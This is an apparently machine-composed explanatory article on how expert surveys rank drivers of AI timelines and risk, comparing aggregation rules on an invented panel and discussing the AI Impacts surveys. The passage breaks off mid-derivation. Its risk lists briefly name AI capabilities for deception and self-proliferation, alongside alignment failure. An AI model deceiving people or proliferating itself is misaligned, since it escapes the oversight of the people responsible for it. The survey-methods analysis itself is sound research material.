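# Ranking the drivers of AI timelines and AI risk from expert surveys, and how far the rankings depend on the method

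## What a ranking of drivers is and how one is made

Researchers who survey experts on artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask for a date or a probability, such as the year by which AI systems will do most valuable work as well as people, or the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Some also ask what that date or probability depends on. A driver is a factor or event that experts believe changes the date of advanced AI (its "timeline") or the size of its risks. A ranking of drivers lists the experts' replies in order of importance.

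Such surveys are a form of expert elicitation, the structured collection of judgments from selected experts. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) traces the formal use of elicitation to the mid-twentieth century and describes its main purpose as summarizing limited knowledge temporarily, so that policymakers have something to use until more research is done. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in medicine, where analysts ask experts to estimate a treatment's effect when no suitable trial exists. Elicitation is harder for advanced AI because nobody has observed it yet.

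### Drivers of timelines and drivers of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard list of drivers for timelines, attributing progress at the frontier to compute, algorithms and data. Compute means the hardware, software and infrastructure that developers use to build and run AI systems. Data means the text, images and synthetic material they train them on. Algorithms improve when a model reaches the same performance with less compute. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of about five a year, algorithmic efficiency by roughly two to six, and training datasets by two and a half.

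Funding underlies every driver on the list. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests reading one variable of its model as AI firms' budget for data, compute and researchers. Another driver is AI that does AI research. If AI systems take over all AI research and development (R&D), what follows depends on r, the returns to research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains r as a balance between the increase in effective research labour and the increasing difficulty of finding further improvements. Progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1, but fades if r is below 1 because diminishing returns outweigh the added labour. The paper cites Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. A shortage of compute or data could still hold the process back, and the evidence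 on compute is mixed.

These drivers overlap, which makes them hard to rank. Researchers have usually measured algorithmic progress against time, but compute budgets rose steadily over the same years, by about 4.1 times a year for notable models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that many of the measured gains resulted from this growth in compute. If so, a survey would record a disagreement between an expert who credits algorithms and one who credits compute, even though both may be describing the same history.

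The drivers of AI risk usually considered are competition between developers, dangerous capabilities and failed alignment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines competitive dynamics as a race in which developers or states build and deploy AI quickly for advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It defines dangerous capabilities as those that raise a system's potential for mass harm, such as deception, weapons development, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. Alignment fails when an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

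### Causes, signs and harms

Lists of drivers tend to mix causes, harms and early signs. Competition between developers is a cause, since slowing the race would presumably change the risk. Mass unemployment is a harm, so it is part of the outcome whose size people want to know. Other items are only early signs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies survey their own researchers on how much AI tools speed up their work, how many hours a week the tools save, and whether the tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher. A jump in those answers would be a good reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but reporting smaller numbers would not delay it.

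*CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models find informative questions, treats a crux as an intermediate question whose answer can shift beliefs about a larger one. If U is the larger question and Q is the crux, learning the answer to Q changes a forecaster's probability that U resolves as yes from P(U = 1) to P(U = 1 | Q). This change can be large even if Q has no influence on U, just as a falling barometer changes the weather forecast without causing the storm. These probabilities alone therefore don't show whether Q is a cause of U or only a sign of it. Predicting what happens when somebody deliberately changes Q requires a causal model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point to Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a mathematical framework for the effects of deliberate interventions.

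Jackson and colleagues also distinguish hazards from adverse events and the resulting harm. An AI system able to help design a pathogen would be a hazard, an attack with the pathogen would be an adverse event, and the deaths would be the harm. Saeri and colleagues used a list that includes competitive dynamics, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. An expert who rates all of these on one scale has to compare a cause with some of its possible effects, and may count the same damage under both.

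Some items are hard to classify as either signs or causes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat the degree to which AI accelerates AI research as a sign, calling it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. If r is above 1, it is also a cause. How to classify such an item then depends on what the reader wants to use it for.

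### Who uses the order

People rank drivers because they cannot attend to all of them. Saeri and colleagues cite two risk management standards that recommend setting priorities. The AI framework from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for organisations to triage risks because resources are finite. The international standard ISO 31000 recommends ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and spending on mitigation in proportion to the expected harm. Under such a rule, a risk's rank largely determines its share of the budget.

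The order of the drivers guides monitoring and policy attention as well as research funding. Sarma and colleagues want governments to follow several leading indicators in real time and to decide in advance which observations should make them revise their plans. A ranking offers a ready-made way to choose those indicators.

A ranking that mixes causes, signs and harms will mislead at least one of three groups of readers. Funders of research to reduce a risk need causes, because changing a mere sign does not reduce the risk. People who monitor progress benefit from signs, including harmless ones. Regulators who divide their attention by expected damage need harms and their probabilities. A ranking may also influence the development it describes. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which can speed up the development they predict.

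### The choices behind a ranking

A study begins by choosing its panel, the people whose judgments it will collect. Knol and colleagues describe an elicitation on ultrafine air pollution in which the organisers searched the literature for people who had written at least two relevant papers, asked them to nominate experts, and invited those with the most nominations. According to *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), most reports of elicitation in clinical trials give little or no justification for the choice of experts. A hand-picked panel is not a random sample, so its ranking cannot be treated as an estimate of what the whole profession thinks.

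Practitioners cited by Knol and colleagues recommend a panel of at least six experts and see little benefit beyond twelve. The sixteen guidelines that Bojke and colleagues reviewed agree on five to ten. But these recommendations are for expert elicitation in general, which is most often used to estimate the value of a parameter, such as one describing how bacteria spread in a chicken-processing plant. They don't establish whether ten people are enough to rank twenty disputed drivers.

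Studies of AI often add superforecasters to the panel. These are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-term forecasting questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of a group of volunteers self-selected for their interest in forecasting. They earned the title on questions with a deadline and a verifiable answer, and "what matters most for AI risk?" has neither. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting either AI researchers' knowledge of the field or superforecasters' forecasting skill above the other when the subject is human-level AI.

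The next step is to list the items to be ranked. Saeri and colleagues started from 1,725 documented risks, most of which an earlier review had sorted into 24 groups, and the experts rated the groups. The boundaries between groups are partly a matter of convenience. Dangerous capabilities are one entry, and weapons and cyberattacks are another. Saeri and colleagues explain that the two "answer different questions" but overlap in practice, since an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Splitting or merging items can greatly change where they rank. An expert who may pick three drivers and thinks compute matters most will use one pick if compute is a single entry, but could use all three if the list has chips, electricity and data centres instead.

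The form of the question matters as much as the list of items. Scores show how far apart two items are, provided that the experts read the scale the same way. Experts who rank the full list must separate items they consider equal, and their rankings do not show how far apart the items are. If experts pick only their top three, an item that all of them would place fourth gets no votes. Free-text answers avoid the organiser's list but favour whatever comes easily to mind, a bias that Knol and colleagues call availability.

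Conditional probabilities look more exact, and they still leave the order open. Let p be the present forecast, q the probability of some event, and p₁ and p₀ the forecasts if the event does or does not happen. Consistency requires that

p = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀.

An imaginary forecaster gives advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. She thinks there is a 20% chance that growth in compute stalls first, which would lower her forecast to 20%. Her forecast without a stall must then be 45%, so that the two average to 40% when weighted by their probabilities. She also thinks there is a 2% chance that a war destroys most chip production, which would lower her forecast to 5%; without the war, it would be about 40.7%. The war ranks first by the size of the drop, at 35 points against 20 for the stall. The stall ranks first by the average movement she should expect, up or down, at 8 points against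 1.4 for the war. The same beliefs give both rankings, but the first is more useful for preparing for these events and the second for deciding which to watch.

There is direct evidence that the task given to experts can change the order of their rankings. Knol and colleagues describe an elicitation on genetically modified oilseed crops in which experts rated sources of uncertainty from 0 to 1 by their effect on the conclusion of a risk assessment. The same experts then divided poker chips among those sources according to how much they would invest to remove each one. Experts with settled priorities should produce roughly the same order both times, but the two orders were not very consistent. The experts may have misunderstood a task, or the two tasks may have appealed to different motives, but the investigators could not follow this up. Knol and colleagues also report that even slight rephrasing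 of questions has shifted numerical answers by 4 to 15%.

An aggregation rule combines the experts' answers into one group result. It may average scores, add up points for each place in a ranking, or count majorities, and each method can produce a different order from the same answers. Experts can also reach a common judgment through discussion, which *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) calls behavioural aggregation, as opposed to mathematical aggregation of separate answers. Many protocols fall between the two. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in rounds, see what their peers wrote and may revise their answers. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it, experts each make an estimate alone and give written reasons, discuss their disagreements as a group, and then make second estimates,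 which need not agree.

An aggregation rule also gives each expert a weight. Equal weights treat all experts as equally knowledgeable, which is seldom true according to *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021). Weights that experts assign to themselves reward overconfidence. Organisers can instead weight experts by their performance on questions whose answers the organisers already know. But no record of such performance exists for the arrival of advanced AI, and a good score on related questions is at best a proxy.

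The way an analyst treats missing answers can change a ranking, but it gets too little attention. In an elicitation on two flame retardants, *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, the experts complained that the form let them mark very low confidence but not "I don't know" or "out of my expertise", a distinction they considered very important. Suppose that ten of twenty experts rate a driver 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and ten leave it blank. The average of the answers given is 4.5. If the analyst takes a blank to mean "unimportant" and enters a 1, the average falls to 2.75, which may well move the driver from the top of the list to the middle. The problem is worse with free-text answers, because an expert who never mentions data may think it trivial or take it for granted.

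The last step is to choose a cutoff for the top group. Readers usually remember only the top five of twenty-four items, even if the fifth and sixth are almost tied. Saeri and colleagues use a 10% probability of catastrophe as a reference level for comparing risks. They warn that 10% is not an objective threshold, and that small changes in how the scale defines its levels could move an item across it.

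Part of this fragility can be measured with the bootstrap, which redraws the panel with replacement to see how much the ranking varies. For a panel of twenty, a computer draws twenty names, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so some experts appear more than once and about seven, on average, are left out. It then recalculates the ranking and repeats the process thousands of times. A driver's place in the top five is secure if it appears there in 95% of the redrawn panels, but depends largely on who happened to take part if it appears there in only 55%. Drivers that also stay in the top five under a different aggregation rule may be called a stable subset. Because every redrawn panel consists of the same people answering the same questions about the same list, the bootstrap cannot show what other experts would have said, or how these experts would have answered a different question.

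There is also no accepted procedure to follow. Bojke and colleagues found few choices on which all the guidelines agree, and little empirical evidence for most of the recommendations. The flame-retardant experts argued that the procedure could have influenced their results. It is similarly uncertain which parts of any ranking of what drives AI timelines and AI risk reflect what the experts believe, and which parts reflect how they were asked and how their answers were combined.

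## How one set of expert rankings yields several orders

Suppose that nine experts have each ranked the same five drivers of AI timelines, and the organisers only have to combine the answers. This panel is an invention, made up to show how the rules differ:

- Two experts rank compute first, then algorithms, research automation, funding and regulation.
- Two rank compute first, then algorithms, funding, research automation and regulation.
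- Three rank research automation first, then algorithms, funding, regulation and compute.
- Two rank funding first, then research automation, algorithms, regulation and compute.

Four of the nine experts rank compute first, and the other five rank it last. The top driver is compute, algorithms or research automation (AI that does AI research), depending on the aggregation rule.

In the formulas below, n is the number of experts and m is the number of drivers. Expert i ranks driver d in place rᵢ(d), where 1 is the top. N(d, e) is the number of experts who rank d above e.

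### Counting places

First-place voting, or plurality, gives each driver a score equal to the number of experts who put it first:

F(d) = number of experts i with rᵢ(d) = 1.

If only first places count, compute wins with 4, against 3 for research automation and 2 for funding. This rule is easy to explain, and experts only have to name their top driver, which is useful because someone who is sure of the most important driver may have no considered view about the fourth and fifth. But it ignores all the lower rankings, and a majority of this panel ranks compute last. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician, raised this objection in 1770. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) illustrates it with 21 voters who give three options 8, 7 and 6 first places. The rule Borda proposed instead ranks the three in the reverse order.

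The Borda count gives a driver one point for every driver that an expert ranks below it:

B(d) = Σᵢ (m − rᵢ(d)).

With five drivers, the Borda count gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to fifth place. Algorithms now come first with 25 points, although no expert ranked them first. Research automation has 24, funding 20, compute 16 and regulation 5. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) defends the rule because it uses more information than its rivals. Counting only first-place votes ignores experts' second and third choices, and voting on each pair separately ignores how an expert's choices combine into one ranking.

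However, the equal point gaps between places are a choice. If a first place were worth 5 points and the other places kept their values, research automation would beat algorithms by 27 to 25. The experts' answers don't determine whether a first place should be worth one or two points more than a second place.

Median rank avoids points altogether. It lines up the nine places that a driver received and takes the middle one:

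M(d) = median of r₁(d), …, rₙ(d).

The main reason to use a median is that a few unusual answers hardly change it, but it also produces ties. Algorithms and research automation both have a median rank of 2, followed by funding at 3, regulation at 4 and compute at 5. Compute's median also describes the panel poorly, because it doesn't show that four experts ranked compute first.

### Counting majorities

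Other rules begin by comparing the drivers two at a time. Research automation beats compute, algorithms and funding by 5 experts to 4, and regulation by 9 to 0. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, the driver that beats every other one in these comparisons. Algorithms beat funding by 7 to 2, regulation by 9 to 0 and compute by 5 to 4. Compute loses to all four other drivers, even regulation, by 5 to 4.

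Copeland's rule counts the victories:

C(d) = number of drivers e with N(d, e) > n/2,

usually with half a point for a tie. Research automation scores 4, algorithms 3, funding 2, regulation 1 and compute 0. The rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, which neither first-place voting nor the Borda count guarantees. It also treats a victory by 5 to 4 as equal to one by 9 to 0, so it can rest a whole order on very thin majorities. The loss of a single expert from this panel could turn several of its victories into ties.

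Kemeny's rule uses the size of each majority. It considers every possible order R of the drivers and calculates the order's support, the total number of individual comparisons that agree with it:

S(R) = Σ N(d, e), over all pairs in which R places d above e.

The method chooses the order with the greatest support, meaning the one that matches the most comparisons by the experts. Nine experts each comparing ten pairs make 90 comparisons. Ranking research automation first, followed by algorithms, funding, regulation and compute, matches 64 of them, and no other order matches more. The Borda order matches 62, and the best order that begins with compute matches 60.

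Five drivers have only 120 possible orders to check, but the number grows quickly as the list gets longer. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every long list. Young thinks modern computers make this difficulty largely moot, and he is probably right for a list of drivers.

The table gives each rule's result for the full list, and for a shorter list without funding and regulation.

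| Rule | All five drivers | Without funding and regulation |
|---|---|---|
| First places | compute 4, research automation 3, funding 2, algorithms 0, regulation 0 | research automation 5, compute 4, algorithms 0 |
| Borda count | algorithms 25, research automation 24, funding 20, compute 16, regulation 5 | research automation 10, algorithms 9, compute 8 |
| Median rank | algorithms 2, research automation 2, funding 3, regulation 4, compute 5 | research automation 1, algorithms 2, compute 3 |
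| Copeland | research automation 4, algorithms 3, funding 2, regulation 1, compute 0 | research automation 2, algorithms 1, compute 0 |
| Kemeny | research automation, algorithms, funding, regulation, compute | research automation, algorithms, compute |

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model is a statistical model of how rankings arise. It gives each driver d a positive weight w(d) and imagines an expert who fills the list from the top. At each step the chance of picking a driver equals its weight divided by the total weight of the drivers still available. The probability of the complete ranking d₁, d₂, …, dₘ is then the product, for k from 1 to m − 1, of

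w(dₖ) / [w(dₖ) + w(dₖ₊₁) + … + w(dₘ)].

If compute had a weight of 5, algorithms 3 and funding 2, an expert would rank them in that order with probability 5/10 × 3/5, or 30%. An analyst finds the weights that make the experts' rankings most probable, then orders the drivers by weight.

The weights show how far apart the drivers are. The model also works when experts name only their top three, because the product can stop after the third choice. But one set of weights has to describe the whole panel, which implies that a driver that often comes first will seldom come last. If compute had a 4-in-9 chance of first place and the other four drivers had equal weights, compute would come last under the model in about one in forty rankings. In the invented panel, five experts out of nine put it last. An analyst could fit separate weights for each camp, but that would produce two orders.

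### Deleting two drivers

The right-hand column of the table assumes that each expert keeps the three remaining drivers in the same order as before. Four experts rank compute first, algorithms second and research automation third, and the other five rank them in reverse. Research automation wins under every rule. It overtakes algorithms in the Borda count, and it overtakes compute in first-place voting because the two experts who preferred funding now rank it first.

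No expert has changed their mind about algorithms and research automation, so the reversal in the Borda count must come from the deleted drivers. Young points out that a driver's Borda score is also the total number of comparisons it wins. Algorithms get 7 points against funding, and research automation gets 5. Algorithms trail research automation by one point in their direct contest, but the two extra points against funding put them one point ahead. Funding finishes third either way.

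The economist Kenneth Arrow made this kind of dependence central to voting theory. His condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the group's order of any two options to depend only on how individuals order those two. IIA compares two sets of rankings of the same list, so it doesn't strictly apply when an option is deleted. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, extends it to deletions by treating an absent candidate as one whom every voter ranks at the bottom. If all nine experts move funding and regulation to the bottom, the Borda count gives research automation 28 points, algorithms 27 and compute 26. The group's order of algorithms and research automation has reversed although no expert changed how they order the two, so the Borda count violates IIA.

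Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond Borda. With three or more options, no rule satisfies both IIA and the four other conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings. Its result must be an order, possibly with ties, but never a cycle. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group must too. No individual can be a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's.

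Comparing drivers by majority, one pair at a time, does satisfy IIA, but it can produce a cycle. Young retells an example from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician and philosopher, as a vote by sixty people on three ways to reduce crime. More police beats longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beats training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats more police by 35 to 25. Kemeny's rule breaks the cycle by overriding the narrowest majority, which gives the order sentences, training, police. If training is removed, however, police ranks above sentences. Kemeny's rule therefore violates IIA as well, and removing a driver leaves the order of the others unchanged in the invented panel only because that panel's majorities form no cycle.

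Kemeny's rule satisfies a weaker condition, which Young calls local independence. If several drivers are adjacent in the group's ranking, their relative order stays the same when all the drivers above and below them are removed. Adding weak options that rank at the bottom therefore cannot change the order of the options above them. The Borda count does not satisfy this condition. In another of Young's examples, a hundred voters rank three serious options and three weaker ones, and removing the weaker ones reverses the Borda order of the serious ones.

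This matters in practice for surveys of drivers because the organisers decide what goes on the list. They could unintentionally change which driver ranks first by adding a weak one for completeness.

### Kemeny's rule as an estimate

Young's main defence of Kemeny's rule goes back to Condorcet, who treated votes as judgments that may be mistaken. Assume that the drivers have a correct order. Assume also that each expert judges any pair correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and that all these judgments are independent. If R is the correct order, the probability of the panel's answers is proportional to

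p^S(R) × (1 − p)^(90 − S(R)).

Because p is larger than 1 − p, this probability rises with the support S(R). Kemeny's order has the greatest support, so it is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the order under which the answers received were most probable.

The formula also shows that nine experts can establish little. With p = 0.6, each extra agreement multiplies the likelihood by 1.5, so the Kemeny order is only 2.25 times as likely as the Borda order and about five times as likely as the best order that ranks compute first. In a simpler example from Young, a hundred people with the same p split 55 to 45 between two options. The majority's choice is then about 58 times as likely to be right as the other.

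When experts disagree about values instead of facts, there may be no correct order to estimate. Young argues that Kemeny's rule still makes sense as a compromise. It picks the order with the smallest total distance from the experts' rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. In the invented panel, that total is 26. Young also shows that Kemeny's rule is the only one with local independence and four standard properties: it treats all experts alike, treats all options alike, respects unanimity, and, if two separate groups reach the same order, gives that order for the groups combined.

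Two of the assumptions behind the estimate look doubtful for AI experts. The first is that p is the same for every pair of drivers, when some pairs are surely harder to judge than others. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, by Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon, drops this assumption. The second is that experts judge independently, and this one is harder to fix. Experts who have read the same papers and worked in the same laboratories are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

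Even if every assumption holds, the most likely order need not begin with the driver most likely to be on top. In his earlier article *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, first published in 1988, Young corrects Condorcet on this point and says that Borda's rule sometimes gives the sharper estimate of the best option. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) summarizes the result that the Borda winner is the most likely top option if judgments are noisy enough, whereas Kemeny's rule gives the most likely full order at any level of noise.

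The invented panel shows both effects. If all 120 orders are equally plausible at the outset, we can find the likelihood that algorithms are the top driver by adding up the likelihoods of the 24 orders that begin with algorithms, and do the same for research automation. Algorithms come out ahead if p is below about 0.59, and research automation if p is higher. Kemeny's order begins with research automation on either side of that threshold. Two readers with the same assumptions and the same answers from the panel could therefore correctly choose different rules, if one wants to know which driver matters most and the other wants the whole order. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* connects these two aims with a sequence of rules for lists of intermediate length.

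Other rules are harder to justify as estimates. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) found that only some common rules are the maximum-likelihood estimate under at least one pattern of independent errors. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) explains that such a rule must be consistent, meaning that if it picks the same winner from two separate panels, it must also pick that winner from their combined answers. Copeland's rule can fail this test, so when used to pick a winner it is not the maximum-likelihood estimate under any such pattern, though it may still summarize majorities well.

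### The case for Borda

Maskin defends the Borda count by arguing that IIA is too strong. He accepts one reason for the condition, preventing vote splitting, where two similar candidates divide their supporters and let a third win. But he thinks a weaker condition would do this, and that IIA also stops a rule from considering how strongly people hold their preferences.

Rankings contain some indirect evidence of strength. If an expert places a third option between x and y, the gap between x and y is probably larger than if they were neighbours. Maskin proves that the expected gap is larger, provided that an outside observer has no prior reason to treat the options differently. He therefore proposes that the group's order of x and y may depend only on how each individual orders them and how many options each individual places between them. First-place voting and runoff elections violate this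 condition. Maskin shows that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies it together with several undemanding conditions, such as equal treatment of voters. His proof assumes what is in effect an infinitely large electorate. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding a condition that small changes in voters' preferences should not affect the outcome too much.

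On this view, the reversal after funding is deleted is not a defect. Only two of the nine experts place anything between algorithms and research automation. Both rank the drivers in the order compute, algorithms, funding, research automation, regulation. Under the Borda count, funding's position counts as a sign that these two experts prefer algorithms by a wider margin, so each of their rankings gives algorithms a lead of two points over research automation instead of one. Without funding on the list, each lead shrinks to one point, and research automation wins.

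Whether this is reasonable depends on how the list was made. Maskin's observer cannot tell the options apart in advance, but a survey organiser can, and often knows that some entries are closely related. If the list splits compute into three entries, an expert who ranks all three between algorithms and regulation appears to hold a much stronger opinion about algorithms and regulation than an expert who saw compute as a single entry, even though the only difference is how the organiser divided the subject. Maskin's argument works best when the entries are distinct and comparable, and in lists of AI drivers they are often neither.

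### Combining scores instead of ranks

If the strength of an opinion matters, a survey can ask for it directly. Suppose the nine experts estimate how many years sooner each driver could bring advanced AI. The four who favour compute say ten years for compute and at most two for any other driver. The five who put compute last say zero for compute and at most three for research automation. Compute then averages about 4.4 years, and research automation at most 2.6. In a majority vote, research automation beat every other driver and compute lost to them all. The averages put compute well ahead of research automation, even though all nine rankings can stay the same.

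Average scores also keep the remaining items in the same order when one is removed, as long as experts do not adjust their scores to the length of the list. For example, the averages for algorithms and research automation stay the same whether or not funding is on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes grades and scores as a way to avoid Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that use only rankings.

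Arrow left scores out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's without a common unit. Maskin adds that you can test a ranking someone claims by offering them a choice, but there is no comparable test for how strong their preference is. He also warns that scores give people more opportunity to exaggerate than rankings do, even with only two options.

These objections are weaker for some surveys of AI than for elections. Years and percentage points of probability mean the same thing to every expert, so estimates in those units can be averaged without comparing how strongly people feel. Ratings of importance from 1 to 5 have no such shared unit. Even with a shared unit, the experts who give the largest numbers have the most influence on the average. In the example above, compute ranks first because four people chose ten years. Using the median would remove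 that influence, and the estimate for compute would drop to zero.

### When the rules agree

With only two drivers, all the ranking rules above reduce to a majority vote. They also agree when every expert gives the same ranking, and usually when the experts' rankings differ only slightly from a common order. The rules are more likely to disagree when there are more drivers or when the experts split into opposing camps.

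There are still limits to how much the rankings can differ between rules. All nine experts rank algorithms, research automation and funding above regulation, and no rule in the table puts regulation above any of them, though first-place voting ties it with algorithms at zero. The Condorcet winner, research automation, must also score above average in the Borda count. It wins each of its four comparisons with at least 5 votes, so it gets at least 20 points, and the average for the five drivers is 18. Compute loses all four of its comparisons, so it gets at most 16. Research automation is in the top two under every rule in the table, while compute moves between first and last.

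A recent study of business forecasts suggests that different methods of combining rankings may seldom conflict in practice. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had AI language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The models and managers compared projects in pairs, and the investors ranked all 30. The researchers combined the predictions using the Borda count, Copeland scores, total pairwise wins, and z-scores, which put each evaluator's scores on a common scale before adding them. They report substantively similar results from all four methods. Under every method, combining evaluators seldom improved on the best individual one.

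This is evidence against assuming that every panel behaves like the invented one, but it is weaker than the number of methods suggests because three of the four are closely related. An evaluator whose choices form a strict ranking gives each project as many wins as Borda points. All such evaluators also have the same average and spread of wins, so converting their wins to z-scores doesn't change the overall order. If everyone on a panel answered this way, the Borda count, total wins and z-scores would produce the same order, and only Copeland's rule could produce a different one. The language models' choices may not always have formed a strict ranking, so the three methods could still differ, but probably not by much.

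The evaluators also had an easier task than experts ranking AI drivers, because they predicted one measurable quantity for 30 separate projects. Many of their rankings were similar. Those from most versions of GPT-5 had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 with one another, where 1 means an identical order.

Csaszar and colleagues were mainly interested in how well a combined order matched the money raised across all 30 projects, and they show detailed results only for z-scores. A correlation across all the projects can miss large differences at the top. The managers' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.19 with the outcome, against 0.45 for the best investor. Yet the managers' top five projects raised 85% of what the five most successful projects raised, compared with 50% for the investor's top five. Two aggregation rules could match the overall outcome about equally well and still choose different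 projects for the top five.

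## The AI Impacts surveys: which inputs researchers credit for AI progress

Surveying more experts may make a ranking less dependent on one or two of them. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Most of the questions are about timelines and risks, but one set can be used to rank the drivers of progress. In it, respondents estimate how much slower AI would have advanced with half as much of a given input.

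### Who answered

The organisers write to people who recently published at leading AI venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and drew 352 and 738 respondents respectively, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In 2023 the organisers added three conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that they wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. They had first offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone.

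The latest round went out in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that 19,874 authors at the same six venues were invited and 2,052 replied (10%). After the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The organisers think the sample probably under-represents researchers at the frontier AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. This is a problem for a question about inputs, because those researchers are arguably best placed to judge what additional chips or staff would achieve.

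### Half of each input

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about five inputs: researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, effort to enlarge training datasets and make them available, funding, and progress in AI algorithms. Respondents imagined that only half as much of an input had been available over the past decade, and estimated the effect on the rate of AI progress on a scale from 0% (no difference) to 100% (all the progress would have been lost).

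Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most. Funding and training data ranked in the middle, and researcher effort and algorithms ranked lowest. Grace and colleagues consider all five inputs substantial, and take the fairly even estimates as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver.

The 2024 preprint charts the means, medians and quartiles of the estimates but has no table of values, and its text does not give the number of answers for each input. According to *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a reply to critics of the survey, the organisers sent most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents. For 2023 that would be roughly 140 to 1,400 people.

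Individual views on each input varied widely, and far more people answered exactly 0% or 100% than the organisers expected. The organisers suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% for funding meant that AI would have made no progress in ten years with half the funding, and it is hard to believe that many researchers think that. Respondents who thought they were being asked how much progress would have remained would have answered 100% to mean that nothing was lost.

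Such answers can change the ranking if the analyst uses means. Suppose that everyone who understands the questions thinks progress would have been 40% lower with half as much training data and 35% lower with half as much funding. If one respondent in five misreads the funding question and writes 100, the mean for funding rises to 48%, above training data. The median for funding stays at 35%.

Medians have a different weakness. People favour round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median to the next popular number. In 2023 the median answer for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. Portfolio reports that it was 10% in the 2024 round. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The chart of inputs marks both the mean and the median, but the preprint describes a single order without specifying which it follows, so readers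 can't assume that both give the same order.

There is also little evidence that the order is stable over time. Grace and colleagues compare their dates and risk estimates with those of earlier rounds, but not their results on inputs, even though they kept the old form of the computing question to match previous surveys. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) goes straight from observed rates of progress to the possibility of an intelligence explosion, without the discussion of inputs that came between them in the preprint. Portfolio's account of the latest round does not cover inputs either.

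### Why the halves are not equal

Computing may have ranked first partly because respondents imagined a larger cut to it than to the other inputs. For the other inputs, they imagined half the amount over the past decade. For computing, they imagined costs falling about half as far on a logarithmic scale over "the last n years". If the cost of computing actually fell by a factor of 20, half as far on a log scale would be a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Computing would then end the period about 4.5 times as expensive as it actually was, and a fixed budget would buy only 22% as much of it, whereas respondents who imagined half the funding still had 50% of the money.

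The inputs also differ in kind. Assume, as a simplification, that AI progress is the sum of a part due to cheaper hardware and a part due to better algorithms, with shares h and a that add up to 1. Halving one part reduces total progress by

h/2 for hardware, or a/2 for algorithms.

An expert who credits hardware with 60% of past progress and algorithms with 40% should therefore answer 30% and 20%. On this model, neither answer can exceed 50%, however important the input is.

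Researcher effort needs another formula, because it is something that produces progress and not a part of progress. If algorithmic progress is proportional to effort raised to a power λ, halving the effort reduces algorithmic progress by

1 − (1/2)^λ.

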